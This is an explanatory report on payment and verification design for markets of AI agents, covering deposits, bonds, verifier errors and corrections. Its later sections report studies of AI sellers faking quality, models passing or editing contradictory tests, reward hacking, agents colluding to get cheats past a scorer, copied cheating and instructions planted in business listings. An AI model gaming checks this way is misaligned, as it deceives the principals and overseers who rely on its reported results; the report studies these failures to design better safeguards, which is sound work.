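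The United States, Canada and Japan use surety bonds to deal with this problem. A specialised company, the surety, guarantees the contractor's work. If the contractor fails, the surety either gets the job finished or pays the buyer up to a fixed amount. Because it bears this risk, the surety examines the contractor's finances and charges weak firms a higher fee, which they have to include in their bids. In the example, with interest at 5%, a bond of 40 raises the bid of a firm with no assets from 60 to 82, while a solvent firm bids 102. With a bond of 80, every firm bids 104 and the project always gets finished.

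In Calveras and colleagues' model, the best size for a bond depends on how uncertain the project's cost is, how many firms might bid and how much a bankruptcy would cost the buyer, but not on the project's expected cost. The American practice of requiring a bond for the full contract price can therefore be excessive. In the example, it would require a bond of about 105, although a bond of 80 already removes all the risk.

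### When the agent owns nothing

An AI agent has only the money its operator puts in its wallet, so the operator sets the cap on the agent's losses. An operator could put 20 credits in a wallet, let the agent bid on jobs with fines above 100 credits, and abandon the wallet after the first failure, whereas a contractor would have to wind up a company to avoid a fine this way.

The principal could hold the operator liable instead, but it would need to know who the operator is and be able to sue. Otherwise, it has to collect the deposit before it awards the work.

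Deposits are cheaper for most AI work than for construction because the work takes less time. At 5% annual interest, tying up 110 credits for fifteen minutes costs practically nothing. If hidden flaws take six months to appear and the principal keeps the deposit until then, the cost is 2.75 credits per job. An operator with a thousand such jobs open at once would need 110,000 credits in deposits.

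Unlike a surety bond, a deposit also gives no outside firm a reason to examine the contractor. Calveras and colleagues make this point about letters of credit, under which a bank promises to pay the buyer but first makes the contractor pledge assets of the same value, so the bank takes no risk and has no reason to examine the contractor. Firms without enough money can't bid, and those that do bid have less left to cover unexpected costs. A deposit from an agent's wallet works in much the same way. A surety for AI agents could let operators with little money compete, but it would have to predict failures better than the agents do, and it would need some protection against operators that switch to a cheaper model after buying the bond.

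### Deposits in a market of AI agents

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated online market called TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. Sellers chose to make high- or low-quality products and could advertise either as high quality. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

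The platform fixed the prices. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. In one version of the market, sellers could attach an $8 deposit to a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality product sold as high quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and win the deposit.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
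|---|---|---|
| Genuine high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Honest low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Fake, no successful challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Fake with a deposit, successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a fake with probability p, a seller that attached a deposit to it expects 6 − 8p. Honest high quality earns 4, so it pays better when

6 − 8p < 4, or p > 0.25

The general condition gives the same answer, since a fake earns $2 more than a genuine product and the fine is $8. But this compares single products, and each seller had only $18 per round to spend on production, enough for nine fakes or four genuine high-quality products. If deposits don't come out of the same budget, nine fakes earn 54 − 72p dollars and four genuine products earn $16, so honest selling earns more only when p is above about 0.53.

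Lei and colleagues ran each version five times. The table shows averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and optional deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine high-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality products sold | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234.0 | $1,625.4 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776.0 | $1,485.4 |

Fakes fell from 13% of sales to 3%. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 21.5 and 9.4, but the drop is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

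It is less clear that the threat of losing a deposit caused it. Deposits were optional, and the buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer. A seller that cared only about profit would have sold fakes without deposits and kept the full $6. Lei and colleagues' theoretical argument for deposits works only if buyers reject any claim of high quality made without one. Honest sellers would then attach deposits, which cost them nothing, and cheats would lose either the sale or the deposit. These buyers weren't that selective, but the sellers' instructions did warn that products might go unsold.

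The totals also include no lost deposits. Multiplying the sales by the profits on genuine products, honest low-quality products and unchallenged fakes gives exactly the sellers' total of $1,625.4, and the buyers' total works out the same way. Either the remaining fakes carried no deposits, or nobody successfully challenged them, or the totals leave those payments out. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o sellers cheated less when the rules offered deposits, but not that they learned from fines.

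With ratings alone, the GPT-4o sellers also earned less than a quarter of the maximum profit. The most profitable strategy, selling nine fakes in every round, would have earned the ten sellers $5,400 per run. A seller that found this strategy would be harder to deter than the ones in this test.

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in markets without deposits about five known weaknesses of reputation systems. All of them said they would switch to low quality in the final round, and 63% of answers favored escaping a bad reputation by starting again under a new identity. Fewer answers favored exploiting buyers' ignorance at the start (43%), cutting prices to build up a reputation quickly (23%) or cheating before ratings became visible (16%).

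Lei and colleagues describe these answers as autonomous exploitation, but each question spelled out an exploit and offered it as one of two options. One question told every seller that it already had many bad reviews because of its own fraud. The answers show what GPT-4o was willing to choose when the question suggested an exploit. The sellers' actions in the runs reported alongside the interviews are better evidence. Sellers reset their identities about 11 times per run and listed 131.6 fakes, nearly three times as many as in the ratings-only market in the table.

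Another test posted alarming news in a channel where sellers could talk to one another. When the news was about higher platform fees, fakes averaged 7.4 per run with ratings alone and zero with deposits. When it was about an urgent loan payment, the averages were 9.6 and 1.0. But when the news was that competitors had cut prices by 18–25%, deposits hardly helped, and the averages were 9.8 and 8.0. The standard deviations were about 7, so this last difference may be chance.

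Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits work less well when competition reduces the profit from honest work. That would make sense in a real price war, since a smaller honest profit increases the gain from cheating. But the platform's prices never changed in this market, so the sellers were reacting to a message rather than to a drop in profit. Fakes were much rarer in all these markets than in the earlier one with ratings alone, possibly because the sellers could talk. That difference is about as large as the effect of the deposits.

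### AI sellers and human buyers

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) report an earlier experiment with human buyers, which had 250 participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They found that AI sellers deceived buyers and that deposits on advertising claims limited the deception. Lei and colleagues add that honest sellers' profits rose in this experiment.

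The same research group's working paper on truth warrants shows how buyers respond. Its 250 participants each played up to seven rounds and could buy up to three of seven products per round. The sellers were simple programs with fixed strategies, such as always cheating or cheating only after building up a good rating. Half the participants saw only ratings, and the other half also saw which products carried a deposit.

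In the market with deposits, a product with a deposit sold 0.31 more units per round than one without, and its seller made its first sale 3.3 rounds earlier. Part of this advantage came from sales lost by the other sellers, whose products sold 0.19 fewer units than in the market without deposits. Products with deposits cost 12 instead of 10, but buyers had no more money to spend, and total sales fell by 11.4%. People were clearly willing to pay for the guarantee. But the sellers followed a script, so their behavior can't show whether deposits deter lying, and the claim that false advertising fell is marked in the draft as still needing a statistical test.

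Some buyers challenged true claims, apparently hoping to win the deposit. They lost their challenge fees because the experiment's judge made no mistakes. If the judge sometimes made mistakes, deposits would give buyers a reason to dispute good work.

### The cost to honest bidders

Honest bidders sometimes fail and pay fines too. With a fine of 150 and a 10% chance of failure, a careful bidder expects to pay 15 per job and will raise its price to cover it. The principal gets the extra 15 back on average through the fines, so neither side loses if neither minds risk.

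The risk of a loss does matter to a small operator. If bidder 3's operator starts with 200 credits and its first job fails, it has 30 left, too few to attempt another. If the operator decides not to bid, or can't afford the deposit, the principal has to settle for bidder 2. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that very large fines are a practical drawback of their mechanisms.

Large infrastructure projects have run into the same problem. According to ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value*, bond requirements have grown so large that they price out potential bidders. In response, some US states have cut the required bond from the full cost of a project to a quarter or a third.

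Fines can also exclude AI bidders that underestimate themselves, as the $2 penalty did with GPT-5.2 in Fradkin and Krishnan's simulated auction. With a penalty of $0.50, a model could have won by stating a chance of success just above one-third, instead of two-thirds. The smaller penalty would have let in more bids from capable but cautious models, but it would also have done less to deter exaggeration.

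Holding back the whole payment until completion can be a mistake for similar reasons. In *On Cost Overruns in Procurement*, Birulin and Izmalkov (2013) study contractors that have limited credit and limited liability and may face unexpected costs. They find that the buyer can save a lot by paying part of the price when it signs the contract and the rest on completion. An agent that has to buy computation as it works could run short of money in the same way. But if the agent can keep the advance without finishing the task, the principal has to count the advance as part of what the agent could gain by lying.

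### Paying to withdraw

A fine for failure can keep a bidder working on a job that someone else should take over. Suppose a bidder agrees to do a job for 100, expecting it to cost 60, then discovers it will cost 150. Another bidder would do it for 110. If the first bidder has to finish, it loses 50, and the work costs far more than it needs to.

Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed leveled commitment contracts for such situations. In these contracts, either side can withdraw at any time by paying the other a price set in advance. If the price is 30, the first bidder withdraws and loses 30 instead of 50. The principal pays the replacement 110 but receives 30, so the job costs it 80 instead of 100. Neither side has to prove why the job became more expensive, and neither needs to have foreseen the increase when signing.

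The exit price should roughly equal what the withdrawal costs the principal, which here is 10. At that price, the bidder leaves only if finishing would cost it more than 110, which is when the replacement is cheaper. At 30, it would stay even if finishing cost 125, although the replacement would be cheaper. Free withdrawal would encourage bidders to overpromise, inspect the task and keep only the easy jobs. The principal's loss usually grows as the deadline approaches, which is a reason to raise the exit price over time.

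Sandholm and Lesser also considered bidders and principals that act strategically. A party that wants to leave may wait, hoping the other side will withdraw first and pay the exit price. Some contracts then continue even though ending them would be better overall. They showed that contracts with an exit price can still leave both sides better off than binding ones, and can make deals possible that neither side would accept without a way out.

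The benefit of an exit price for AI bidders depends on whether they can tell when a job is going badly, which Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. An exit price is more useful when the bidder gets clear evidence of trouble, such as a computing bill that already exceeds the agreed fee.

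## Verifying delivered work

Every outcome-based payment, fine and deposit depends on a verdict about the delivered work. Verifiers make mistakes even when no bidder tries to fool them, and those mistakes can change who wins the auction and how much the winner earns. A principal that knows how often verifiers make mistakes can adjust its payments to correct for them.

### False passes and false fails

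The false-pass rate, a, is the chance that the verifier accepts unsound work. The false-fail rate, b, is the chance that it rejects sound work. A bidder with success probability p then has

Pass probability = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

False passes and false fails both favor unreliable bidders. In the running example, a false-pass rate of 0.1 raises bidder 1's chance of passing by 0.05 but doesn't change bidder 2's, because bidder 2 never fails. A false-fail rate of 0.05 lowers bidder 2's chance by 0.05 but bidder 1's by only 0.025.

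Much larger errors occur in practice. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), language models judged software patches without running them. For the median coding agent, GPT-5 mini accepted 66% of the patches that had failed the project's tests and rejected 13.1% of those that had passed. Under the outcome-based rule, each bidder does best by reporting its pass probability. The table shows the net value it would then declare.

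| Bidder | No errors | a = 0.1, b = 0.05 | a = 0.66, b = 0.131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 80 | 131 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 82 |
| 3 | 129 | 122 | 118 |

With the small errors, bidder 3 still wins. Its expected profit rises from 19 to 22, and the principal's expected payoff falls from 110 to 107. With the large errors, bidder 1 wins because reliability hardly affects the verdict, and the principal's expected payoff is only 63. In this example, the wrong bidder wins once a + b exceeds about 0.64.

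Bidders that did nothing wrong also pay fines because of false fails. Bidder 2 would never pay a fine if the verifier were perfect, but with b = 0.05 it would pay one on 5% of the jobs it won.

### Correcting payments for known errors

The principal can remove these distortions by replacing the result x, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with

Corrected result = (x − a)/(1 − a − b)

If a check passes unsound work 10% of the time (a = 0.1) and fails sound work 5% of the time (b = 0.05), a pass counts as 1.06 and a fail as −0.12. The corrected result then averages 1 for sound work and 0 for unsound work, so a bidder's average corrected result equals its success probability.

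Under the outcome-based rule, the winner now receives V times the corrected result, minus W. Its expected payoff is again pV − c − W, so the earlier proof still applies. Bidder 3 receives 112 after a pass and pays 135 after a fail, instead of receiving 100 and paying 110, and its expected profit returns to 19.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, apply it to proper scoring rules. Suppose a rule pays S₁ for a given forecast if the work is sound and S₀ if it isn't. The corrected payments are:

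- After a pass: ((1 − a)S₁ − bS₀)/(1 − a − b)
- After a fail: ((1 − b)S₀ − aS₁)/(1 − a − b)

The bidder's expected score is the same as if the principal knew the truth, so an honest forecast remains its best report.

The correction makes payments more volatile because it multiplies the gap between a pass and a fail by 1/(1 − a − b). With GPT-5 mini's median error rates, the gap is 4.8 times as large. Bidder 3 would receive 232 after a pass and owe 773 after a fail, on a task worth 210. Few bidders could pay that fine, and capping it would bring back the problems of limited liability. The gap grows without limit as a + b approaches 1. When a + b equals 1, sound and unsound work are equally likely to pass, so no correction can help.

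### Error rates that differ between bidders

The correction also requires error rates that are known and equal for all bidders. Suppose the principal assumes that 10% of unsound work passes, but 20% of bidder 1's does. Bidder 1's corrected result then averages 0.56 instead of 0.50, which is worth an extra 12 credits per job.

Li's results suggest that such differences are large. The patches came from 35 public versions of one coding agent, most of them built on different models, working on 250 software bugs. GPT-5 mini's false-pass rate ranged from 9.5% to 90%, depending on which version wrote the patch. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ranged from 7.5% to 95%, and GPT-6 Sol's from 2% to 69%. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of a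 second coding agent. This could happen without any agent gaming the judge, because a better programmer's mistakes may look more convincing.

When Li used a judge's error rates on one version of an agent to correct the judge's verdicts on the next, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li used the projects' tests to decide which patches were correct, so some of the false passes may be good patches that a faulty test rejected. But faulty tests alone seem unlikely to explain differences this large between agents.

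A principal could estimate the judge's error rates separately for each bidder by thoroughly checking a sample of that bidder's work. This is hardest for reliable bidders because they produce few failures. A bidder that succeeds 90% of the time fails about ten jobs in 100, and if the judge's false-pass rate is 0.1, an estimate from ten failures is typically off by about 0.09. The thorough checks also measure the bidder's success rate directly, so the judge's verdicts add less information. In Li's data, once 80 tasks had trustworthy labels, adding the judge's verdicts reduced the uncertainty about the difference between two agents by only 5%.

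A verifier's error rate also depends on the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, describes a verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A correction based on the average error rate would underpay bidders that take hard tasks.

### What each method can observe

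A principal can choose among several kinds of verifier, or combine them.

| Method | What it can observe | Main cost | Typical unintended error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Behavior on chosen inputs | Writing good tests | Passes incomplete work, fails unusual but valid work |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether every step follows from the stated assumptions | Writing the claim and proof in formal language | The formal claim differs from what the principal meant |
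| Model judge | The text of the work and any evidence supplied with it | A few model calls | Accepts plausible but wrong work |
| Human acceptance | Fit with needs that nobody wrote down | Expert time | Reviewers disagree |
| Random audit | Whatever a thorough check can find | A thorough check on some jobs | Misses most individual errors |
| Duplicate execution with a referee | Whether two results differ | At least twice the work | Both bidders make the same mistake |
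| Buyer challenge | Faults that appear in use | Inspection and delayed payment | Nobody looks for the fault |
| Peer prediction | Whether reviewers agree | Several reviews per job | Reviewers share a mistake |

### Tests and human reviewers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that tests can reject sound work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs that engineers had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 bugs that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions for 59.4% of those 138 bugs.

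In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention, so a correct fix without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task's description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole set is probably lower than 59.4%. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500, or about 16%, would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated the share at between 5% and 10%.

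Unlike a random 5% chance of rejection, a flawed test can fail nearly every bidder on one task and none on the next, so the correction would compensate bidders only on average over many tasks. A flawed test can also reward knowledge it wasn't meant to test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on release notes from its training data.

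OpenAI at first recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the flaws let incorrect solutions pass. AI-assisted reviewers found that the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks was a test that covered too little of the requested feature, while engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

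False passes become much more common if the principal wants code it can use as delivered. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to not fixing the bug. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike human contributors, the models couldn't revise their patches after a review.

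METR's estimate allows for inconsistency among the maintainers, who approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Human acceptance may therefore have a false-fail rate of up to about a third. The true rate could be lower, because the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and some of the original approvals may have been mistakes.

These results also affect how to read the forecasts in MarketBench. Fradkin and Krishnan asked models for the chance that they would complete a task "correctly" but counted a test pass as success. A model that applied a stricter standard than the tests would look underconfident even if its forecast was accurate by that standard.

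Better tests are possible but take a lot of work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition on which maintainers spent more than 40 hours per task. Each task's author tries to pass the tests with a deliberately incomplete solution, then writes a valid but different solution to see whether it fails. A language model can also adapt the tests to details such as the function names a bidder chose. The company reports 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro. Forty hours may be reasonable for a benchmark that many models will take, but for a one-off task it could easily be longer than the work itself takes.

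### Model judges

A model judge can assess things that tests can't, such as whether a report answers the question. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models check one written requirement at a time, using 2,458 human-labelled pairs of a requirement and a piece of AI-generated work. The best model scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding agents at work. These scores average the accuracy on met and unmet requirements. Human checkers scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per requirement.

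A score of 94.7% means that a and b add up to about 0.11, which is much better than Li's result. This is probably because Peng and colleagues' judges could look for evidence of one specific requirement, whereas Li's had to work out whether code would run correctly. But errors accumulate when a job has many requirements. If a judge wrongly rejects 5.3% of met requirements and its errors are independent, a sound report with ten requirements passes all ten only 58% of the time. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a real principal's list may contain many such requirements.

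Repeated votes by one judge helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, because more votes can't fix a mistake the judge makes every time. How much a panel of different models would help is less clear. Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, which suggests a panel could help. But one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

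Model judges seem to do worse when quality depends on professional judgement. *FrontierFinance* (2026) compares a model judge's scores with those of human experts on financial tasks. A detailed scoring guide raised the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still consistently overrated the AI-generated work.

### Audits, duplicates and challenges

Random audits let the principal correct payments without knowing a or b. The principal runs a cheap verifier on every job and a thorough check on a random share f of them. Jobs without an audit keep the cheap verdict. For an audited job, the principal uses

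Corrected result = cheap verdict + (audit result − cheap verdict)/f

The adjustment applies with probability f and is 1/f times the less thorough verifier's error, so it cancels the error on average. This works even if error rates differ between bidders, as long as the thorough check is accurate and bidders can't predict which jobs the principal will audit.

If the principal audits a tenth of all jobs and the thorough check costs 50 credits, auditing costs an average of 5 credits per job. An unsound job that passed the cheap verifier counts as −9 when an audit catches it, so on a task worth 210 credits, the bidder loses 2,100 credits compared with a pass. More frequent audits make this loss smaller, and the principal can audit valuable jobs more often as long as it divides each audit's correction by that job's chance of being audited. Economists study when to inspect under the name "costly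 state verification", after a 1979 model by Robert Townsend in which one party can learn another's true result only by paying for an inspection.

For computations with one right answer, the principal can give the same job to two bidders and call in a referee only if their results differ. The referee uses a binary search to find the first step at which the bidders' records differ, then reruns only that step. Finding it among a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described a practical version of this method in 2011. It gives the right answer as long as at least one bidder is honest. Most work by AI agents is harder to compare, because two sound patches or reports are rarely identical. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake, in which case their results match and the principal doesn't call the referee.

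Another option is to accept all work unless the buyer challenges it within a set period, as in the markets with deposits. This takes little effort when faults are obvious, but otherwise the buyer has to decide whether to look for them. If an inspection costs 5 credits and proving a fault earns 100, inspecting is worthwhile only if the buyer expects more than 5% of the work to be faulty. Buyers therefore stop inspecting when bidders are nearly always honest, which makes cheating safe again. The principal can keep them inspecting by occasionally planting a known fault and rewarding whoever finds it.

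### When nobody knows the right answer

If no check can establish whether work is sound, the principal can still pay reviewers according to how their reports compare with those of other reviewers. This is called peer prediction. In Liu and Chen's version, three randomly chosen reviewers assess each job. If s is the share of jobs that are sound, the chances that one, two or three of three reviewers chosen in advance all pass a job are:

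- One reviewer: s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a
- Two reviewers: s(1 − b)² + (1 − s)a²
- Three reviewers: s(1 − b)³ + (1 − s)a³

The principal observes these three frequencies over many jobs and solves for s, a and b. It can then score each reviewer against another reviewer's verdict, using the same correction as for a test with known errors. It only needs to know in advance whether more than half of the jobs are sound, because it otherwise couldn't tell reviewers who all reversed their verdicts from honest ones. *Replication Markets* (2020) used this kind of score for forecasts of whether research claims would replicate.

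In simpler versions of peer prediction, reviewers can also do well by all giving the same answer without looking at the work. Liu and Chen note that people in experiments reached these dishonest outcomes more often than the honest one. Their version pays nothing if every reviewer passes everything, because the equations then give a = 1 and b = 0, which means the verdicts contain no information.

The equations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for AI reviewers. If the reviewers were three copies of one model and always agreed, all three frequencies would be equal. The solution would then be a = 0 and b = 0, so the reviewers would appear to be perfect however often they were wrong.

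### Why some tasks are easier to verify

A formal mathematical proof is close to ideal for verification. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so it is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof of the stated theorem. But that theorem might not be what the principal wanted. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems, which found some statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. They also describe a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

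Tests cover only part of what software has to do, and research reports are even harder to verify. A reviewer can check a report's format, figures and citations, but it takes much more work to find out whether the argument is right or leaves out something important. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format requirements and 86.4% on logic requirements.

A business strategy offers even less to check. The company that follows it sees one result, perhaps years later, which also depends on luck and on how well the company carried it out. The company never learns what the alternatives would have achieved. The principal can pay for features a reviewer can check, such as accurate market data, but a strategy could have all of them and still be bad.

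## Bidders that game the verifier

Bidders can deliberately cause some of a verifier's mistakes by delivering unsound work that exploits how the verifier checks it. If payment depends on the verdict, such work earns as much as sound work. An auction can therefore end up hiring whichever bidder is best at deceiving the verifier, even if its rules make truthful bidding every bidder's best strategy.

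### Why truthful bids can favor the best deceiver

Let p be a bidder's success probability and g the share of its faulty work that passes, and assume that the verifier never rejects sound work. The argument runs as follows:

1. The principal can't see directly whether work is sound, so it pays according to the verdict.
2. Under the outcome-based rule, the winner then expects to earn V × pass probability − cost − W.
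3. By the same proof as before, a bidder's best report is therefore its pass probability.
4. The principal hires the bidder with the highest declared net value, which is now the bidder with the highest V × pass probability − cost.
5. The pass probability is p + (1 − p)g, so a bidder can win with a high g instead of a high p.

The claim that bidders report their pass probability assumes that they know it and respond to payoffs. A bidder that reported its success probability instead would lose auctions it could have won at a profit, which would give its operator a reason to retrain or replace it. A bidder trained on test results may treat passing as the definition of success, and so report its pass probability without intending to deceive.

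Suppose a fourth bidder joins the running example. An attempt costs it 20, it succeeds 30% of the time, and 60% of its faulty work passes the verifier.

| | Bidder 3 | Bidder 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60 | 20 |
| Success probability | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share of faulty work that passes | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pass probability | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Apparent net value | 129 | 131.2 |
| True net value | 129 | 43 |

Bidder 4 wins. It receives 81 when its work passes and pays 129 when it doesn't, so it earns 22.2 on average, or 2.2 after its cost. The principal pays an average of 22.2 for work worth 0.3 × 210 = 63, so it expects to keep 40.8. Without bidder 4, it would have hired bidder 3 and kept 110.

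The principal records every pass as worth 210, so it would appear to keep 129 per job, 19 more than before bidder 4 arrived.

No payment formula based only on bids and verdicts can prevent this. A bidder with the same cost that succeeded 72% of the time, and never got faulty work accepted, would make the same bid and receive the same verdicts, and the principal would be right to hire it. The principal needs other evidence about the work to tell the two apart. The correction for known error rates doesn't help much either, because the principal must know g to use it, and bidder 4 can change g and has an incentive to hide it.

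The payments also influence how bidders spend their effort. Raising p by one percentage point raises the pass probability by 1 − g points, while raising g by one point raises it by 1 − p points. For bidder 3, a point of p adds ten times as much as a point of g. For bidder 4, a point of g adds 0.7 points and a point of p adds 0.4, so it gains more from getting better at gaming than at the work, if both take the same effort.

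### How often AI agents exploit their tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured something close to g. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, and told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A solution that followed the description could not pass, so every pass was a violation. On tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Bidder 4's 60% is therefore realistic for a model that can read and edit the tests. On short programming problems with one wrong expected result, however, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the time.

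Results for newer models range from zero to about 80%. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's test results, covers two Claude models. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects findings from several evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut next to very hard security problems.

| Model | Test | Cheating | Source |
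|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0% of cases | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% of cases | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, in which agents recreate complex programs | About 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful solutions | Rogero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard security problems with a planted shortcut | 55.4% of cases | OpenAI |
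| GPT-6 Astra | Hard security problems with a planted shortcut | 0% of cases | OpenAI |

The 80% includes failed attempts to cheat, while the 63% is the share of successful solutions that another model judged to be copies of a known fix. Several of the tests also used tasks that were impossible or nearly impossible to complete honestly.

Serious cases are much rarer in ordinary use. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions that classed nearly 2% as severe. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior of any kind in 0.135% of them for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra. But an auction selects for high pass probabilities, so the bidders it hires aren't average. The tasks may also be harder than average. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. According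 to Rogero's summary, models that behave well on the standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. In 72% of the cases of cheating, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale, often that the exploit was legitimate problem-solving.

An agent's results can look much better when passing the verifier counts as success, even if the agent cheated. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, though METR considers neither figure robust. A principal that looked only at verdicts would record the larger one.

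It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero reports that more capable models cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench.

### Fooling judges and buyers

A principal could have a model look for cheating in work that has passed the tests. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, the monitoring models caught 86–89% of the cheats on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. A bidder that expected to be monitored could also try to disguise its cheating.

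If the principal is an AI agent that chooses by reading what bidders write, a bidder can mislead it before any work begins. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of problem in a simulated market. AI agents acting for up to 100 customers searched for restaurants or contractors, questioned the agents of up to 300 businesses, and placed orders. An order had value to the customer only if it included every item and feature they had asked for.

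Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation by comparing plain business descriptions with five kinds of misleading ones. Some of the misleading descriptions contained fake credentials, invented reviews or alarming claims about competitors, and others contained instructions aimed at the customer's model. The researchers report vulnerabilities across the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

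A business could also exploit the buyers without lying, by responding first. Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. The models also made worse choices when they had more businesses to choose from. When a search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

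A sealed-bid auction that ranks bids by a formula avoids these problems, because neither the order of the bids nor their wording affects the score. But the same problems could return at the verification stage if a model judge reads the bidder's own description of what it delivered.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation worked together for days to get cheats past its scorer, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

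Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. About four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received an ImpossibleBench problem with a faulty test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and allowed agents to abort with an explanation.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in new teams, whose shared record of submissions was still empty. Vaid found that the gap came from one sentence telling teams that the record would mark a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Anyone running an auction that pays for passing a test has to tell bidders much the same thing.

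When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

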